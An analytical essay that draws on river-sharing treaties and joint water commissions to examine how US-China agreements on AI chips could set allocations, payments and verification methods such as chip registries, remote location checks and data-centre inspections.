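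Suppose American customers buy 400,000 units of a chip in its first year. China can then buy up to 200,000. In the second year, American customers start switching to a newer model and buy only 100,000 more units of the original chip. The American total is now 500,000, so China's limit rises to 250,000. If China has already bought 200,000, it can buy only 50,000 more, a quarter of what it bought the year before. The manufacturer may have many more unsold chips that China wants, but China's limit depends on how many chips American customers have bought.

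This makes the formula especially restrictive for older chips, the ones the US is most willing to sell. It also rules out chips designed only for the Chinese market, such as Nvidia's H20, because a chip with no American sales would have a limit of zero.

The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. American customers therefore come first in a shortage, and China may get nothing even if sales to it are well below the 50 percent limit.

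The drought clause on the Colorado also ties a downstream country's share to American use. But Mexico is guaranteed a volume that the US can reduce only in an extraordinary drought and in proportion to reductions at home. China has no guaranteed amount, and the link to American demand always applies. A downstream state negotiating a compute agreement would probably want a share of production instead, or a minimum that the seller could reduce only if its own customers also received less.

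### Why compute is hard to measure

Even for water, a sharing formula needs to cover quality as well as volume. The 1944 treaty between the US and Mexico required the US to deliver a certain volume of the Colorado's waters, "whatever their origin", and set no limit on salt. In the 1960s the US met this obligation partly with salty drainage from Arizona farms, which damaged Mexican crops. The two countries agreed on a salt limit in 1973.

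Chips vary in many more ways. Total processing performance, the American measure, corrects for one of them, bit length. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give the same score.

But the score doesn't include memory. An H200 has about the same score as an H100, although it can fetch data from memory over 40 percent faster. The H20 scores only about 2,400, yet its memory is also faster than the H100's. When an AI model writes text for a user, its speed often depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory than on its peak calculation speed. A country capped by the American measure could buy more than six H20s for every H100 it gave up, and might be able to serve far more users with them.

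The January 2026 rule partly addresses this by limiting both processing performance and memory bandwidth. Exporters must also report how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, how much memory its package contains and how much power it uses. An independent American laboratory must check the chip's technical specifications. Having several limits helps regulators decide whether a chip is too powerful to sell, but is less useful for dividing a total supply, because the parties need a single number to add up.

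The 50 percent condition avoids this problem by comparing sales of the same chip. 200,000 H200s are half of 400,000 H200s, whatever the unit. This approach doesn't help if one country makes Nvidia's chips, another makes Huawei's, and the two countries have to agree on how many of one chip equal how many of the other.

A chip is also more like a pump than a volume of water, because the amount of computing it does depends on how many hours it runs and how well the software uses it. Large training runs often achieve less than half of a chip's peak speed, and better software can get more computing from the same chips. Negotiators could count hours of use instead of chips, but they would then need to monitor what happens inside each data centre.

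A compute agreement would probably have to use an imperfect score that combines processing speed and memory, with weights that the parties revise every year or two as chips change. The revisions would be contentious, because each new set of weights would change the countries' shares.

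## Payments and exchanges between upstream and downstream

An upstream state that honours an allocation formula gives up water it could have used, so it usually wants something in return. This may be a side payment, meaning money or goods given for restraint or delivery, or a concession on another issue, as when Syria promised Turkey to restrain Kurdish insurgents.

### A worked example

Suppose 10 units of water arise in the upstream state each season and none arise in the downstream state. A state that uses x units gains 20x − x². The first unit is worth 19, and each further unit is worth 2 less than the one before, so the tenth is worth 1.

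Without an agreement, the upstream state uses all 10 units of water and gains 100, while the downstream state gains nothing. If the upstream state let one unit through, it would lose 1 and its neighbour would gain 19. Letting more through raises the combined gain until each state has 5 units. If a sixth unit moved, the upstream state would lose 11 and its neighbour would gain only 9. With an equal split, each state gains 75, for a total of 150 instead of 100.

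The upstream state is 25 worse off, so it must receive at least 25. The downstream state is 75 better off, so it will pay at most 75. Any payment between 25 and 75 leaves neither state worse off than before.

This assumes that the water belongs to the upstream state. If the downstream state had a right to the whole river, the best division would still be 5 units each, but the upstream state would have to pay for its share. This helps explain why downstream governments dislike paying for water, since paying seems to concede that they had no right to it.

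### Dividing the gain

Ambec and Sprumont (2002), in *Sharing a River*, looked for a payment that both sides could regard as fair. They required that no state or group of states end up with less than it could get on its own, and that none get more than it could if the others did not exist.

In the example, the upstream state could get 100 on its own, and would also get 100 if its neighbour did not exist. The two limits are equal, so it must end up with exactly 100, made up of 75 from its water and a payment of 25 from the downstream state, which keeps the other 50. In general, Ambec and Sprumont's rule gives each state the amount it adds to the total gain of the states above it. If a third identical state lay farther down the river, the best division would give each state a third of the water. The total would rise from 150 to about 167, and the third state would get the extra 17.

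Ambec and Ehlers (2006), in *Sharing a River among Satiable Countries*, present the rule as a compromise between the two old doctrines of sovereignty over rivers. The lower limit reflects the upstream state's claim to all the water in its territory, and the upper limit reflects the downstream state's claim that the river should arrive undiminished. They also show that agreement gets harder with more states. A group of states can demand a lot for joining if it expects the others to keep cooperating whether or not it joins. If every group expects this and there are more than three states, there may be no division that meets all the demands. Chip suppliers could have the same problem if each expected the others to sign anyway.

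The obvious objection to the rule is that it gives the whole gain to the downstream state. The upstream state gets 100 with or without the deal, so it has no reason to sign and little reason to comply if it does.

### Why the minimum payment fails

Ambec, Dinar and McKinney (2013), in *Water sharing agreements sustainable to reduced flows*, studied what happens to such deals in a drought. Suppose the upstream state has promised to release 5 units for a fixed payment, and only 8 units arrive. Releasing 5 would leave it with 3 and cost it 45 instead of the usual 25. If the payment is 25, it does better to keep the water and forgo the money. Each missing unit of flow raises the cost of compliance by 10. A payment of 50 therefore covers the cost down to a flow of 7.5 units, and a payment of 75 covers it down to 5, where the promised release would take the whole river.

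Ambec and colleagues prove the general version of this for rivers with any number of states. Of the payments that every state would accept, the largest withstands the worst droughts and the smallest fails first. The problem disappears in their model if both the release and the payment change with the flow. With 8 units in the river, for example, an equal split costs the upstream state 32 and is worth 64 to its neighbour, so any payment between 32 and 64 would work. In practice, river states have complained to each other far more about droughts than about floods. The paper cites a count of 112 complaints about the two from 1950 to 2005, of which 106 were about droughts.

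In this model, the upstream state releases the water and receives the payment in the same season, so if it keeps the water, it loses the payment at once. It is more tempted to cheat if it receives a payment p first and can then keep the water. Cheating gains it 25 this season. If cheating ends the deal permanently, the state will then get 100 in each later season instead of 75 + p, a loss of p − 25 a season.

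The importance of that loss depends on w, the weight the state puts on next season compared with this one. If w is 0.9, a gain of 10 next season is worth 9 today. The loss over all later seasons is worth (p − 25) × w ÷ (1 − w) today. The state will release the water only if this is at least 25, which simplifies to w ≥ 25/p.

Now suppose that each season the downstream state finds a substitute and stops buying with probability q. The upstream state has less future income to lose, so its weight on next season is multiplied by 1 − q. The condition becomes w × (1 − q) ≥ 25/p.

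| Payment | Weight needed if the relationship is permanent | Weight needed if it has a 20 percent chance of ending each season |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | Impossible |
| 30 | 0.83 | Impossible |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The minimum payment is never enough, because it would work only if the relationship were permanent and the upstream state cared about next season exactly as much as this one. A known end date is worse than an uncertain one. If both states know which season will be the last, the upstream state has no reason to release water that season, so the downstream state won't pay for it. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier season, so the deal fails from the start.

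If the water comes first and the money later, the downstream state is the one tempted to break the deal, because it could take its 5 units and refuse to pay. By the same reasoning, it will pay only if the weight it gives next season is at least p/75, so in this case a large payment is riskier than a small one.

Real governments have other reasons to keep their word, such as their reputation and their wider relations with a neighbour. They may also forgive a breach, which makes the penalty for cheating smaller than in this example. But the example is a fair guide to what to look for in a treaty: how far the payment exceeds the upstream state's cost, who has to perform first, and how long both sides expect to need each other.

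### The Columbia River

The Columbia River rises in British Columbia and flows into the northwestern United States. Under a treaty that took effect in 1964, Canada built three dams that hold back the spring snowmelt and release it later in the year. This protects American cities from floods and lets American dams downstream generate more electricity. The reservoirs flooded farmland and displaced about two thousand people in British Columbia, so Canada needed a good reason to build them.

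Under the treaty, Canada gets half of the estimated extra electricity that its storage makes possible at American dams. It sold the first thirty years of this share to American utilities for US$254 million, which helped to pay for construction. The sale expired in stages from 1998 to 2003, and since then the US has delivered the electricity to Canada. The US also paid Canada $64.4 million for flood protection up to September 2024.

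Canada therefore received a lot of money early and might then have been tempted to run the dams for its own benefit. The theory helps explain why it kept to the treaty. Half of the downstream gain in the worked example would be 37.5, well above the minimum of 25, and Canada expected to keep receiving its share of the power indefinitely. Its relations with the US also mattered far more to it than the output of three dams.

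An agreement to split a gain equally can cause disputes when the parties have to estimate the gain. Engineers calculate Canada's share several years in advance from a hypothetical version of the power system. American utilities complained for years that they were giving Canada much more than half of the real benefit.

In July 2024 Canada and the US announced an agreement in principle to update the treaty. It would cut Canada's share of the power by 37 percent at once and by about half by 2033, and give Canada more freedom to run its reservoirs. The US would pay $37.6 million a year, adjusted for inflation, for flood storage until 2044, and another $16.6 million a year for other benefits. Even allowing for inflation, the US would pay more for flood protection than it did under the original deal, and get less than half as much storage. It had bought sixty years of protection in advance, and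 when that period ended it had to bargain again while it had cities on the floodplain and few cheap alternatives.

The governments put the main terms into effect under interim arrangements meant to last about three years. In March 2025, during a wider trade dispute, the US paused talks on a permanent text. The treaty has no fixed end date, so the exchange of storage for power could continue during the pause.

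### Lesotho and South Africa

Lesotho is a small country surrounded by South Africa. Under a 1986 treaty, dams and tunnels carry water from its highlands to the region around Johannesburg. In *Hot Stuff*, Ambec and Dinar (2010) cite the two countries as an example of water being worth more downstream than upstream.

South Africa pays for the works that deliver the water and also pays Lesotho a royalty. To set the royalty, the negotiators compared the project's cost with that of South Africa's best alternative, which was to let the river flow out of Lesotho and pump the water back uphill. They gave 56 percent of the saving to Lesotho and 44 percent to South Africa. Part of the royalty is fixed, and part depends on how much water Lesotho delivers.

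A downstream state won't pay more for water than a substitute would cost. Suppose the downstream state in the worked example could get its 5 units elsewhere for 40. The most it would pay falls from 75 to 40, and the saving to be shared falls to 15. At Lesotho's 56 percent share, the upstream state would get 8.4 of that saving, for a total payment of 33.4. It would then need a weight on next season of about 0.75 to resist cheating. A possible substitute therefore weakens a deal even before the downstream state switches, because it makes the relationship likely to end sooner and lowers the price the downstream state will pay until then. Even slow progress by China on its own chips should have both effects.

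Lesotho has delivered water to South Africa since 1998, and the two countries are building another large dam, at Polihali, to increase the supply. It is hard to tell how much of this reliability is due to the royalties. Lesotho's military seized power in January 1986, during a South African blockade, and the new government signed the treaty nine months later. In September 1998, South African troops entered Lesotho during unrest over an election and seized Katse Dam, the project's main reservoir, killing Lesotho soldiers guarding it. A government so exposed to South African pressure might have kept the water flowing for much less money.

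### Water for fuel on the Syr Darya

Kyrgyzstan controls the Toktogul reservoir on the main tributary of the Syr Darya, which flows on to Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan. The downstream states want the water in summer for cotton and wheat, but Kyrgyzstan wants to release it in winter to generate electricity for heating. Soviet planners ran the reservoir for irrigation downstream and sent Kyrgyzstan fuel for the winter. After 1991 the downstream states charged for the fuel, and Kyrgyzstan began releasing more water in winter, when it caused floods downstream instead of watering crops.

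In 1998 the three governments tried to restore the old exchange by treaty. According to Ambec and colleagues, Kyrgyzstan would release 3.25 billion cubic metres of water in the irrigation season and supply 2.2 billion kilowatt-hours of summer electricity. In return, Kazakhstan would send coal worth $22 million, and Uzbekistan would send gas and electricity worth $48.5 million.

The paper estimates that the release would cost Kyrgyzstan an average of $33.3 million in lost hydropower and was worth $1,633 million to farmers downstream. The agreed payment of $70.5 million was about twice Kyrgyzstan's average loss but only about 4 percent of the farmers' gain. If Kyrgyzstan were paid only its average loss, it would do better to keep the water whenever the flow into the reservoir fell below about 11 billion cubic metres, which happens about 40 percent of the time. But on the paper's figures, the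 release would never cost Kyrgyzstan more than about $35 million, even in a severe drought, so a payment of $70.5 million should have been enough every year.

The exchange still broke down within about six years. Kyrgyzstan had to release its water in summer and trust the downstream states to send much of the fuel in winter. Fuel often arrived late, in smaller amounts than promised or of poor quality. In wet years the downstream states needed less water from the reservoir and wanted to give less in return. The governments had to agree on quantities every year, and they cut the summer release to 1.3 billion cubic metres in 2000 before raising it to 2.5 billion in 2001. Kyrgyzstan could not plan its winters around this arrangement, so it went back to running the reservoir mainly for electricity. In the severe winter of 2007 to 2008 it drained Toktogul to dangerously low levels.

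The estimates value Kyrgyzstan's electricity at a price, but a government whose cities may go without heating probably cares about that risk as well. A downstream state could have removed much of the risk by paying in advance or by storing the fuel in Kyrgyzstan before the summer.

The three states have since revived seasonal exchanges of electricity. They also plan to build Kambarata-1, a large dam upstream of Toktogul, with Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan each owning about a third. Joint ownership would give the downstream states a say in how Kyrgyzstan uses the river and an investment they could lose in a dispute. Outsiders can also finance such projects, as the World Bank and several donor governments did on the Indus.

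### The American charge on chips for China

The US has started to charge for access to advanced chips, but the charge works very differently from payments between countries that share a river. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that in 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of certain weaker chips to China. Later that year, President Trump asked for 50 percent on the more powerful H200. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's CEO, told members of Congress in December 2026 that he had offered 15 percent and accepted 25 percent.

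The US government collects the money indirectly, through an import duty, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 export rule requires laboratory tests inside the US before the chips go to China. The chips therefore have to enter the country, which makes them subject to the duty.

The duty comes from a presidential proclamation issued the same week and published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It sets a rate of 25 percent on certain advanced chips but exempts those for American data centres, research, start-ups, public agencies and several other uses. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export goods, but the proclamation rules out refunds. White & Case's *President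 Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the duty therefore applies to chips not intended for use in the US.

The charge has raised little money so far. In July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter before Nvidia stopped shipping would yield about $600 million if the duty applied to the full price. Those sales were only about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data-centre products that quarter, even though the US had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 of the chips.

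On the Columbia, the downstream state pays the upstream state for a service it can count on for decades. In the chip trade, an American company pays its own government for permission to make a sale. The Chinese buyer may bear some of the cost through a higher price but gets no right to the next shipment, even though Reuters describes the licensing arrangement as negotiated between Washington and Beijing. The president can also change the duty at any time, and the proclamation called for a market review by July 2026 so that he could consider a change.

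Each shipment incurs its own duty, so neither side has to trust the other for long. If the US refuses further licences, it loses only the duty on future sales, and China has not paid in advance for chips it won't receive. Both sides can therefore enter and leave the arrangement easily.

The bargaining over 15, 25 or 50 percent also had no visible connection to the security risk of the sales. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the 2025 deal, saying that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". Huang saw the sales as an opportunity for American industry in a market worth about $100 billion a year.

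Suppose that, in the worked example, every unit used downstream also costs the upstream state 12 in lost security. Releasing 5 units would then cost it 85, which is more than the 75 its neighbour could pay. Releasing 2 units would cost it 28 and be worth 36 to its neighbour, so a smaller sale would still make sense. If the security cost were 20 a unit, no sale would make sense. Selling older chips while withholding the newest ones is consistent with this reasoning, but only if someone has estimated the security cost. A percentage of the price is a poor estimate, because a chip's military value may have little to do with what a cloud company will pay for it.

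### Chips for minerals

China can offer more than money. In its two trade deals with the US in 2025, it eased its controls on rare earths in return for relief from American restrictions. Both were temporary forms of issue linkage.

This kind of exchange has one advantage over cash, because each government can see within weeks whether the other is issuing licences, and neither has to make a large payment first. Kyrgyzstan had no such protection in the months between releasing its water and receiving its fuel.

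But the US and China mostly traded away restrictions that they had imposed only weeks or months earlier. The Columbia dams created new electricity and flood protection for the US and Canada to share, whereas these deals mainly returned trade to where it had been. The deals may also encourage new restrictions, since a government that expects to negotiate has a reason to impose something it can later give up.

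Each side also kept the legal power to restore its controls, and each has been trying to depend less on the other. China's control of minerals will probably weaken before American control of advanced chips does, so China has a reason to use its leverage early and the US has a reason to wait. These incentives are a weak basis for a long agreement.

The river payments that lasted were tied to dams and tunnels that both countries expected to use for decades. The chip deals have so far not been tied to anything similar. The American charge is paid one shipment at a time, and the exchange of licences gives both sides a pause that they can use to prepare for the next dispute.

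## Joint commissions, shared data and inspection

For a formula or payment to work, someone has to calculate how much water was due each month and check how much arrived. On many treaty rivers this is done by a joint commission, a permanent body representing both countries. Its engineers read the gauges, exchange the readings, inspect dams and canals, and prepare accounts for both countries to accept.

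Commissions differ in their powers. The Mekong River Commission gathers data and holds consultations but can't stop a member from building a dam. The Indus commission could also inspect works on both sides of the border. Some commissions can approve or refuse a project, adjust how a treaty operates, or own the dams.

### Equal votes for unequal countries

The United States has about eight times as many people as Canada, but each country appoints three of the six members of the International Joint Commission (IJC). The *Canadian Boundary Waters Treaty* of 1909 requires each commissioner to declare in writing that they will act impartially. The commissioners decide by majority, so neither country's members can outvote the other's, and they have seldom split along national lines.

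A dam that would raise the water level across the border generally needs the IJC's approval. Under the *Canadian Boundary Waters Treaty*, the commission can require protective works and compensation for people on either side. It can then supervise the dam for as long as it stands. The IJC recently closed a 1934 order on a dam in the St. Croix River because the dam is gone, according to Houle in *Read about the IJC’s Recent Activities in Our 2025 Annual Report*.

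Houle counts 15 permanent boards, three offices and more than 200 board, committee and task force members. Much of their work is routine. During the 2025 drought, for example, one board had to balance the level of Osoyoos Lake against the flow that endangered fish needed downstream. The treaty divides the St. Mary and Milk rivers equally, as if they were one river, and an officer from each country helps calculate the shares about every two weeks. Collier (2026), in *Montana residents weigh in as St. Mary-Milk River study nears completion*, reports that the IJC has spent five years studying how the two countries share these rivers.

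The IJC also investigates questions that the governments refer to it, although they don't have to follow its advice. In the 1980s they asked it about a coal mine planned for the Flathead valley in British Columbia, just upstream of Montana. In 1988 the commission recommended against approving the mine as proposed, and it was never built.

The coal mines already operating in the nearby Elk Valley, which also pollute water flowing into the US, took much longer to deal with. The treaty lets either government refer a question to the International Joint Commission (IJC), but by custom the IJC waits for both. The US supported an inquiry by 2022, while Canada held back. The two governments made their joint request in March 2024, according to the IJC's *Extension Granted to International Elk-Kootenai/y Watershed Study Board*.

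According to Labbé (2026), in *What the International Joint Commission’s draft report reveals about B.C. coal mines*, the draft report came out on 30 November 2026, fourteen years after First Nations first sought answers. It identifies 27 pollutants of concern downstream of the mines and estimates that treatment plants capture only about 30 percent of the contaminated surface water. The investigators had 10 million data points, but gaps and inconsistencies kept them from assessing the full extent of the pollution. They recommend an independent science board and better data sharing.

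The two countries now have a common account of the problem, but they could have had one years earlier. A compute commission that needed both governments to request an inquiry could be delayed in the same way, and a fourteen-year delay would span several generations of chips.

### Changing a treaty by Minutes

The International Boundary and Water Commission (IBWC), which applies the 1944 treaty between the US and Mexico, is less independent than the IJC. Its American and Mexican sections are each led by an engineer who takes policy guidance from that country's foreign ministry. But the IBWC does more physical work than the IJC. The US section has more than two hundred employees, and the two sections jointly operate the Amistad and Falcon dams on the Rio Grande and keep the water accounts.

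The IBWC can also adapt the treaty through Minutes, which are written decisions signed by both sections. The sections send each Minute to their governments within three days. If a government doesn't respond within thirty days, that generally counts as approval. Unlike a treaty amendment, a Minute doesn't need a vote in the US Senate. It can fill a gap in the treaty but can't override it. Minute 242, for example, set the 1973 limit on salt in the Colorado.

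The treaty does not define an "extraordinary drought" on the Colorado. Minute 319, signed in 2012, made up for this by tying reductions in Mexico's water to the forecast level of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam. Minute 323, signed in 2017, kept those reductions and added water savings that Mexico can recover if the lake rises far enough. The savings depended on American states adopting a similar plan, which they did in 2019. The table shows three of the steps.

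| Forecast level of Lake Mead (feet above sea level) | Reduction (acre-feet a year) | Recoverable savings (acre-feet a year) | Total (acre-feet a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 to 1,075 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 |
| 1,045 to 1,050 | 70,000 | 34,000 | 104,000 |
| Below 1,025 | 125,000 | 150,000 | 275,000 |

In return, Mexico could store water in Lake Mead for later and receive extra when the lake was high. Under Minute 319, the US also put $21 million into canal repairs and other projects in Mexico, in exchange for some of the water those projects saved. In spring 2014, the two countries released about 105,000 acre-feet of water to revive the river's delta, which had been mostly dry for decades.

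The arrangement worked when the lake fell. Mexico took 80,000 acre-feet less in 2022 and 104,000 less in 2023, and the two governments didn't have to argue about whether the drought was extraordinary. Minute 323 expires at the end of 2026, just before the larger reduction planned for 2027 and 2028.

Minutes have achieved much less on the Rio Grande. Minute 331, signed in November 2024, gave Mexico more ways to deliver the water it owed, including from rivers that the treaty assigns entirely to Mexico. Mexico still ended the five-year cycle owing water. The IBWC could calculate the shortfall to the acre-foot but had no means of making Mexico deliver it.

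Minutes would suit technical changes to a compute agreement, such as new weights in the score used to compare chips. Both sides would still have to agree to each revision, so the agreement would need a default for when they don't.

### Dams owned in common

Mali, Mauritania and Senegal founded the Senegal River organisation (OMVS, from its French initials) in 1972, and Guinea, where the river rises, joined in 2006. Under a 1978 convention, the member states jointly own the main dams, wherever they stand. Manantali, the largest, is in Mali, but Mali can't run it as a purely national dam. A permanent water commission advises on how to divide the water between uses, and companies owned by the member states manage the dams.

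The three founders divided the costs by a key based on how much each expected to gain from electricity, irrigation and shipping.

| | Mali | Mauritania | Senegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of costs | 35.3% | 22.6% | 42.1% |
| Share of Manantali's electricity | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Share of planned irrigated land | 2% | 34% | 64% |

Mali therefore gets about half the electricity but has very little of the irrigated land. It also expected most of the benefit from a shipping route to the Atlantic. Because the states divided benefits instead of water, each could get more of what it needed.

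In 1989, violence between Senegal and Mauritania killed hundreds of people and drove tens of thousands from their homes. The two countries broke off diplomatic relations until 1992, but the OMVS kept working. A state that left would have risked losing its share of dams it was still paying for.

The dams themselves have been less successful. Manantali was finished by 1988 but produced no electricity until 2001, and Mali's shipping route has never opened. Joint ownership gave the states a reason to keep cooperating, but Mali has paid for some benefits it hasn't received.

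### What a compute commission would have to measure

A gauge at the border measures all the water flowing past it, and engineers from both countries can read it without learning anything secret. No single point serves the same purpose for chips. An owner can move them after delivery, and a foreign customer can rent them remotely. A compute commission would have to know how many chips the factories make, where the chips are, who owns them and what they are used for.

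Some of this is much easier to measure than the rest. The table draws mainly on two technical reviews from 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms, and Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* covers methods a government could introduce in about a year.

| Method | What it measures | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by chip factories | Production and customers | Partly in use |
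| Chip registry | Ownership and declared location | Near-term |
| On-site inspection | Location | Ready |
| Timing a chip's replies | Location | Near-term, with a working prototype |
| Cloud companies' records | Use | Ready if the companies cooperate |
| Meters built into chips | Use | Needs years of development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Use | Needs research |

### Production and ownership

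Chip production is probably the easiest to count. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants made the more advanced chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a system that would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. They consider this technically sufficient today, partly because governments could halt production at the few plants involved if tracking failed. They don't assess the legal and commercial obstacles, which could be large.

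Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS already requires chip fabricators to send quarterly reports about certain companies whose designs they manufacture. But these reports go only to the US government. A joint commission would need the same information from Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC, and Beijing may be reluctant to reveal how many advanced chips China can make.

The commission could keep a registry of each chip's serial number, owner and location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry that would record each chip's chain of custody. The technology is fairly simple, but a new registry would have to cover millions of chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to a company. Knowing the company doesn't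 always reveal where the chips are, and Epoch AI's survey of the largest data centres located facilities with only 15 percent of the total.

The parties would therefore have to declare their existing chips when they joined. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that satellite images could help check these declarations. In the study they rely on, a computer program recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed the smaller ones. The November 2026 American rule on overseas data centres applies from about 760 H100s, so enforcing a limit that low would depend much more on records and inspections. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

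### Inspecting data centres and locating chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but intrusive and expensive. The visits depend on good records, because an inspector has to know which serial numbers should be in the building.

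A cheaper method is to ask the owner to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within a day or two. This shouldn't disrupt a data centre much, since operators already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45 percent were replaced each year.

The commission can detect missing chips by checking a fairly small random sample. Suppose 5 percent of a country's registered chips have gone missing. The chance that 60 randomly chosen chips include none of the missing ones is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 5 percent, so the commission would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one. If only 1 percent were missing, it would need to request about 300 chips for the same chance. These sample sizes are almost the same whether the country has 100,000 chips or a million.

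A commission could also check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the area.

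Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so a commission would still need records of chips in transit and storage.

American politicians and companies disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to include a way to check their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says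 Nvidia's representatives told him that the company could do it. They never put this in writing. Two unnamed sources said that Alphabet uses something similar to track its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Together with the working prototype, these accounts suggest that basic location checks are feasible, although nobody has tested them in a dispute between rival states.

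The bill also allows other methods, including audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits and doesn't require surprise visits, which are normal in nuclear inspections. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

Any of these methods would need enough staff. Avellar and Grunewald report that BIS already struggles to enforce its own rules, and that the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would not fully solve the problem. They suggest using accredited private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. An international commission would need a much larger inspectorate than a river commission, as well as auditors both sides trust.

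### Checking what chips are doing

A commission can't tell from a chip's location alone whether it is running a chatbot or training a prohibited model. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that identifies AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power draw and network traffic. But that figure comes from tests on data from cooperative operators, and an international agreement would have to work between governments that distrust each other.

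The same review finds that the methods most useful for a treaty are the least ready. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its calculations, but engineers designed them to find faults. Secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and chips containing them would take another four years to become widespread. Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model is still at the research stage.

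*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six methods so that each can offset the others' weaknesses. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence) and need little new technology, though their effectiveness is uncertain. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Some of the external devices could be added to existing chips, which would avoid waiting years for new ones. All three technical methods still need substantial research.

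A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would monitor a whole cluster's connection to the outside world instead of monitoring every chip. This is closer to a river gauge, because all the data entering or leaving the cluster passes through one place. But the monitoring would supply only raw evidence, so inspectors would need other methods to show that the cluster had followed the rules.

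Inspectors may not need to identify every calculation. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a prohibited training run. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 6.9 million of those were used, the remaining 300,000 are too few for a prohibited run that needs 2 million. But after seven such months the unexplained total would be 2.1 million, so the commission would have to keep a running balance, as the IBWC does with Mexico's water debt.

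Another option is to limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping them in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. These chips could still generate text for users but would be poorly suited to training a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, rates limits built into chips as speculative and external limits on clusters as near-term. It also notes that new training methods need less communication between chips, which could make such limits less useful.

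Both sides would also need to trust the measuring equipment. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had hidden controls. China would probably be just as suspicious of a location system whose servers belonged to Nvidia or the US government. A joint commission could let experts from both countries examine the equipment and give both governments the results.

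To check a developer's records, inspectors may also need to rerun part of the declared work without exposing its data or code. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, but admit that building one would be difficult. The parties could own it jointly and divide the cost by an agreed formula, as the Senegal River states did with the Manantali Dam. Each government would then have its own engineers in the building.

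## Settling disputes under the Indus Waters Treaty

Engineers on a joint commission can measure a river and inspect a dam but still disagree about whether a treaty allows the dam. In 1960 India and Pakistan agreed on who would decide such cases on the Indus, and third parties have since settled two major disputes between them. The procedure stalled in 2016, when the two governments asked for different kinds of third party to decide a dispute. India stopped carrying out the treaty in April 2025, but a court of arbitration has continued to issue rulings without India's participation.

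### The bargain of 1960

When Britain divided India in 1947, the new border left some of Pakistan's canals dependent on gates in Indian territory. In April 1948 the Indian province of East Punjab closed several of these gates for about a month. The Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), a legal defence of India's position, reports that under the agreement that followed, Pakistan could not claim any share of East Punjab's water as a right. Pakistan renounced the agreement in 1950.

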